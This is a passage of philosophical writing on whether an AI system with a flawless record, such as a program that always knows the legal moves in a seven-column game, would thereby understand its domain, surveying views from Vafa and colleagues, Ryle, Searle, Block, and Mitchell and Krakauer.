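A perfect record over a whole domain is much stronger evidence than a nearly perfect one. In the game with seven columns, the random program is right in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the grid. A program that always knows which moves are legal must in some way keep track of which columns are full. Vafa and colleagues generalize this to any domain with a fixed set of situations and rules for moving between them. They prove that if a system allows exactly the legal next steps in every situation, it also allows exactly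 the legal sequences, and they count that as recovering the domain's structure. But their definition concerns only outputs, so a lookup table of unlimited size would satisfy it.

Each test in this section works by finding a case where the system does something that a person who understood the subject would not. A flawless system would produce no such case. Detours and trick positions would not cause errors, and the system would always use terms as it defines them. We could no longer use the tests to tell whether it understood the subject or only behaved as if it did.

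Ryle held that to say someone understands is to describe what they can do, so on his view a flawless program would understand its subject. Turing would presumably have agreed. Penrose thought that judging mathematical truth takes an insight that no algorithm has, so a flawless program would be strong evidence against his view.

Searle would deny that running the program gave the system any understanding, since his Chinese room argument already assumes perfect answers. Dretske would ask whether the system's symbols meant anything to it apart from our purposes. Heck, who thinks that understanding a language involves consciously knowing what its sentences mean, would ask whether the system was conscious. Block would withhold judgment until he knew how the system produced its answers, although its size would rule out a stored list. None of these objections implies that the system will give a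 wrong answer, so asking it more questions could not decide between them.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations "spurious", or the solutions based on them "shortcuts", if enormous systems of such correlations could do everything that human understanding does. They suggest that we might instead recognise a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They think people understand through compact models of what causes what, and a system might be right everywhere without having any. If it could also explain causes correctly whenever someone asked, people who think understanding is an ability would have no reason to count its understanding as a lesser kind.
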